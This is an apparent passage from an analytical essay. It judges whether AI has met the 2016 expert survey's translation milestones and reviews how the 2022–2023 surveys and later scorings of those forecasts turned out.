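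The contest also showed again that automatic scores can be misleading. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably below the best systems.

Speech was the hardest category for translation systems in 2025, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute mostly to errors in the automatic transcripts the systems worked from. Fiction was the easiest, partly because the researchers had too little of it to select the hardest passages. The best systems still struggled with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialist terms, and choosing the right grammatical gender in some languages. In a 2026 contest on English and Turkish scientific texts, models were well behind human experts at following expert terminology, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*. An untrained bilingual would probably struggle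 with specialist terms too, so this weakness is only weak evidence that the models haven't reached the milestone.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that machines outperform many human translators, at least in accuracy. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations now surpass human references on measures of accuracy, although systems ranked differently depending on the evaluation method. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) scored the 2026 contest entries with an automatic metric. Translations people wrote from scratch came 13th on average, while those people made by editing machine output came first or second every time. The metric may just give higher scores to polished or machine-like text, and Kim and colleagues leave that question to human judges.

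For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged human translators to edit machine output when preparing reference translations, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. It also added languages with few speakers, such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Machines have much less text to learn from in these languages, but the milestone covers only popular languages.

### A newly discovered language

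The closest experiments to the Rosetta Stone milestone use Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, published by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues in 2023, tests how well language models translate new sentences to and from Kalamang when given a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. Translations are scored out of 100 by the runs of letters they share with a reference translation. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 44.7 from Kalamang to English and 45.8 from English to Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English to Kalamang about as well as that person.

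The Kalamang test was easier than the survey's milestone in some ways. The models had a grammar book explaining how the language works, while the milestone allows only one document in two languages. They were also compared with one human learner rather than a team of experts. But the test was harder in another way, because the Kalamang materials might not contain every word of the text, while the milestone's document would.

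In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. The models were learning mainly from parallel text, as the milestone requires, so the experiment looks a bit more like the Rosetta Stone. But there is little sign that they could work out a difficult grammar as a team of linguists would. These models are now old, and current ones might do much better.

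### Speech learned from subtitled films

No one seems to have directly tested the subtitles milestone, in which a system learns a new language from subtitled films alone. WMT's 2026 programme had a task on translating video subtitles, but it doesn't test this milestone because the systems have already been trained on the languages.

The closest evidence comes from Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with accompanying text. About 125,000 of those hours were foreign speech paired with English translations, much like subtitled films, and Whisper learned from them to translate speech into English. This suggests that a system can learn to translate from subtitled films, but Whisper learned many languages at once, and nobody withheld one to test whether subtitles were enough to learn it.

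### When AI met the translation milestones

AI probably met the ordinary translation milestone by 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The main evidence for this is the comparison with junior translators. Some doubt remains, mainly because there are no human comparisons in Czech and Arabic. The WMT results across many languages and types of text leave little doubt that AI had met the milestone by 2025. Under the survey's one-year rule, the task was feasible by about September 2021 if the date is based on the end of GPT-4's training, or by November 2022 if it is based on the version that Yan and colleagues tested. Both dates are earlier than the published forecast of 2024. A leading lab might have managed it even sooner with specialised systems, perhaps by 2020, but that is a guess.

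Judging by the evidence published up to December 2026, AI has not yet met the milestone for a newly discovered language. This is only moderately certain, because the Kalamang experiments used much weaker models than today's and none included a team of experts. The forecast was 2033, so it is too early to call it wrong.

Translating speech in a language learned from subtitles was probably feasible by about 2022, some four years before the forecast of 2026. This is the least certain of the three verdicts because it is based on a similar system rather than a test of the task itself, and because the survey didn't specify how good the translations had to be.

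## What experts said in 2022 and 2023, and how others scored the 2016 forecasts

Machine learning researchers answered the essay and translation questions again in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 group's forecasts were two years later than the 2016 group's for the essay and four years later for ordinary translation, even though GPT-3 had been out for two years and ChatGPT was less than four months away. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have been partly lucky. Two writers scored them in early 2023 and were fairly impressed, but both looked only at the form of question that produced the earlier dates.

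### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

For the second ESPAI, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) or ICML in 2021. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 of them (17%) responded, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Almost all the questions had the same wording as in 2016. The third survey, in October 2023, covered six publication venues instead of two and drew 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report about 250 answers per task in 2023, compared with about 40 in 2016.

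Scott Alexander's 2023 article in *Asterisk*, *Through a Glass Darkly*, lists the median dates from the first two surveys. The table below shows those dates for the four milestones and how many years away each was at the time. The last column, from Grace and colleagues, shows how much the average number of years fell between 2022 and 2023, leaving out the most extreme answers.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Fall from 2022 to 2023, in years (confidence interval) |
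|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2023 (7 years away) | 2025 (3 years away) | 1.24 (−0.22 to 2.69) |
| Ordinary translation | 2023 (7 years away) | 2027 (5 years away) | 2.69 (−2.25 to 7.62) |
| Speech from subtitles | 2026 (10 years away) | 2028 (6 years away) | 2.70 (0.77 to 4.63) |
| Newly discovered language | 2036 (20 years away) | 2032 (10 years away) | 2.52 (−0.66 to 5.70) |

The last column seems to measure years from the survey, not calendar dates. If so, the fall of 1.24 years for the essay almost exactly matches the fifteen months between the two surveys, so the expected date barely moved, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. The date for ordinary translation came forward by nearly a year and a half, but the interval is so wide that the date could have moved anywhere from six years earlier to three years later.

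These figures all come from the half of respondents who were asked to name a number of years. The other half were asked for probabilities for fixed years and again gave systematically later forecasts in both surveys, so the medians in the table are probably on the early side.

Grace and colleagues chart the combined 2023 forecast for each task from earliest to latest, without printing the dates. The essay comes second of 39 tasks, behind only writing simple Python programs, and ordinary translation comes ninth. So respondents did expect both tasks sooner than most of the others. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had an earlier combined date in 2023 than in 2022 and 11 had a later one. Judging by another chart, which sorts the tasks by how far they moved, the date for the essay moved later and the date for ordinary translation moved earlier. The comparison with 2016 reflects less well on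 the respondents, because 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare had moved later.

Two other surveys add little here. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019, but they reworded many of the questions. AI Impacts warns that much of their data is not directly comparable. AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when Grace (2025) defended the survey's methods in *FAQ*.

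### Why the dates moved later

On the lenient reading and under the survey's one-year rule, the essay was feasible by March 2022 at the latest, so the right answer in summer 2022 was zero years, while the median answer was three years. Ordinary translation was feasible by November 2022 at the latest, so the right answer was zero or a few months, while the median answer was five years.

Alexander suspects that people without a detailed view of a task name whatever number of years sounds reasonable, and that the same number sounds reasonable whenever they are asked. He compares this to "Platt's Law", Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. If respondents had a fixed number of years in mind, their median date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, and if they had a fixed date in mind, it would not have moved. The median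 movement over the 32 milestones was three years, halfway between the two. Ordinary translation moved four years and the essay two, so the essay forecast was steadier than most.

The medians also cluster on round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years, including the one for ordinary translation. When about half the tasks get the same answer, from folding laundry to winning at poker, the answer probably reflects a general feeling about AI more than knowledge of the task. The typical forecast did fall from ten years to five, so respondents had noticed that AI was getting closer to doing these tasks, but they underestimated how close it was.

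A similar argument is going on about forecasts of AI that can do everything. The combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether such shifts reflect new evidence or the old habit of predicting that the event is 15 to 25 years away.

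Another possible explanation is that the survey's format pushes people towards future dates. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, including some that AI had already done, so that the results would be comparable. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and Alexander's three judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the 2022 respondents put that milestone in 2027. They could have answered zero, and a few did, but others may have assumed that any task on the list was still unsolved and that they had misunderstood it.

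The fixed-years question is even worse for this purpose. Someone who thinks AI can already do the task and someone who is sure it will take five years both have to answer 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years. The method of combining the answers also starts each fitted curve at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined date can never be in the past, whatever people believe. It therefore matters how far in the future the 2023 dates were, but it means little that they were all in the future.

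Alexander makes a good case that respondents were not simply confused by questions about tasks AI could already do. In the judges' view, ChatGPT was the first system to meet five of the milestones, and it came out after the 2022 survey closed. Respondents had no reason to take these five for trick questions, but their median forecasts were still between four and ten years. The essay is not one of the five, since Alexander dates it to 2023. Some of the verdicts on the five are debatable, such as whether ChatGPT gives "good answers" to questions that have no settled answer, but the error is far too large for the question format to be the whole explanation.

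Respondents may also have read the milestones strictly. Read strictly, but without counting AI-text detectors, the essay milestone became feasible around early 2024, so an answer of 2025 is only about a year late. By October 2023, some respondents may also have taken "plagiarism detectors" to include AI-text detectors, which often catch a model's unedited essays. This is speculation, and it wouldn't explain the late answers for every task. The Python milestone covers programs as simple as one that sorts a list, which leaves little room for a strict reading, yet the 2022 respondents said 2025 and Alexander dates it to 2021.

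The respondents had changed too, but this probably matters less. When AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, it could compare authors from the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, with everyone else. The two groups' dates differed by 0.56 years for the essay and 0.50 years for ordinary translation. That comparison cannot show whether NeurIPS and ICML authors changed between 2015 and 2021, when the field grew a great deal. Asking the same people twice would be the best check. AI Impacts did give returning respondents the same questions as before, but Alexander counts only about 45 of them. Since each person saw four of the 32 tasks, only five or six would have been asked about the essay.

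Chance is a more likely explanation for the essay. The 2016 median of seven years came from about twenty people whose views differed widely, and another twenty could easily have given a median of nine. Chance and strict reading together could account for most of that two-year shift. Chance can't explain the whole list, though, because 27 of the 32 medians moved later. For ordinary translation, the best explanation is probably that people were guessing in round numbers.

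### The Rethink Priorities score

In February 2023, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities assessed all 32 milestones in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The researcher judged that AI had met 10, while the experts' forecasts implied about nine. The 22 unmet milestones included the essay milestone and all three translation milestones.

The post summarises the experts' accuracy with a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

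Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of milestones, pᵢ is the probability the experts gave to milestone i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The experts scored 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who picked probabilities at random would score about 0.33.

For the essay, for example, the author started from the survey's age of six and a half years and subtracted one year under the one-year rule, which left 5.5 years. The experts' median probabilities that the essay would be feasible were 10% after two years and 50% after seven, so the author rounded down to 10%, the last probability stated before 5.5 years. With the essay marked as unmet, the squared gap is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If it had been marked as met, the squared gap would be (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Dividing the difference by 32 milestones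 gives a change of 0.025 in the overall score.

Counting the essay milestone as met raises the post's final score from 0.21 to 0.24. In the comments, the author put the score with the essay met at 0.21, but that figure fits the post's original score of 0.19. The author later changed the verdicts on two other milestones, which raised the original score to 0.21.

Rounding down also exaggerates the effect. The 5.5-year mark was most of the way from the essay milestone's 10% point to its 50% point, and a straight line between them gives 38%. The table shows the score for all 32 milestones under both methods, calculated from the medians and verdicts in the post.

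| Verdict | Rounding down | Straight lines between the stated points |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and ordinary translation both unmet | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Only the essay met | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Both met | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Changing both verdicts makes the experts score slightly worse than someone who always says 50% if the forecasts are rounded, but changes their score only a little if straight lines are used. The straight-line method is better because it uses what the experts said about the years in between, and the post's author agrees that rounding down penalises the experts unfairly.

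The author's verdicts on the two milestones were reasonable in February 2023. The post counts only what labs had publicly shown, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March. The author later commented that GPT-4 probably meets the essay milestone, but did not change the score.

The experts scored 0.21, and the post's author thought they had done "a fairly good job", partly because altered versions of their forecasts scored worse. Making every milestone take 1.5 times as long raised the score to 0.26, and making them all come sooner by the same factor raised it to 0.29. This is decent evidence that the experts had the overall pace about right.

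The experts were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The author shuffled the experts' forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, which suggests a bigger advantage for the experts, but this was a single shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. So the experts knew a little about the order. Alexander found the same weakness in the 2022 survey, where the correlation between the order experts expected and the order in which AI met the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2.

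### Alexander's verdict

Alexander compared the 2016 medians with the years when AI met each milestone, and found that the experts had been too early on six and too late on six. His main example was the essay, for which the median forecast was 2023 and which he judged AI to have achieved in 2023. The article calls that forecast "exactly right" and the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling".

Alexander's assessment is too generous. Alexander credits the forecast to a panel of 352 experts, but it came from only about twenty of them, and the combined forecast was 2026. Alexander also ignores the one-year rule. Under that rule, the essay was feasible in 2021 or early 2022, so the forecast of 2023 was one to two years late. The year of the achievement is also uncertain. The article's table lists 2023, but according to its introduction, AI started writing high-school essays "last year", which was 2022.

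Alexander marked ordinary translation as not yet achieved in June 2023. However, the comparison with junior translators suggests that GPT-4 could already translate as well as an untrained bilingual. If it could, the experts were exactly right about this too by Alexander's standard, since their median forecast was also 2023.

### The half of the answers that nobody scored

Both scorings used only the answers of people who had to name a number of years. The Rethink Priorities author left out the other half because the first year they were asked about, 2026, had not yet passed. It now has, so their answers can be scored too. Their median forecast was a 25% chance that the essay would be feasible within ten years. If the essay milestone counts as met, the squared gap is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. For ordinary translation, their median was 50%, which gives 0.25.

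For the people who named a number of years, a straight line between their 50% and 90% points gives a 65% chance after ten years for both tasks. The squared gap between that forecast and the outcome is 0.12. The respondents left out of both scorings therefore did about twice as badly as this group on translation and more than four times as badly on the essay. Their essay forecast was also much worse than an answer of 50% would have been.
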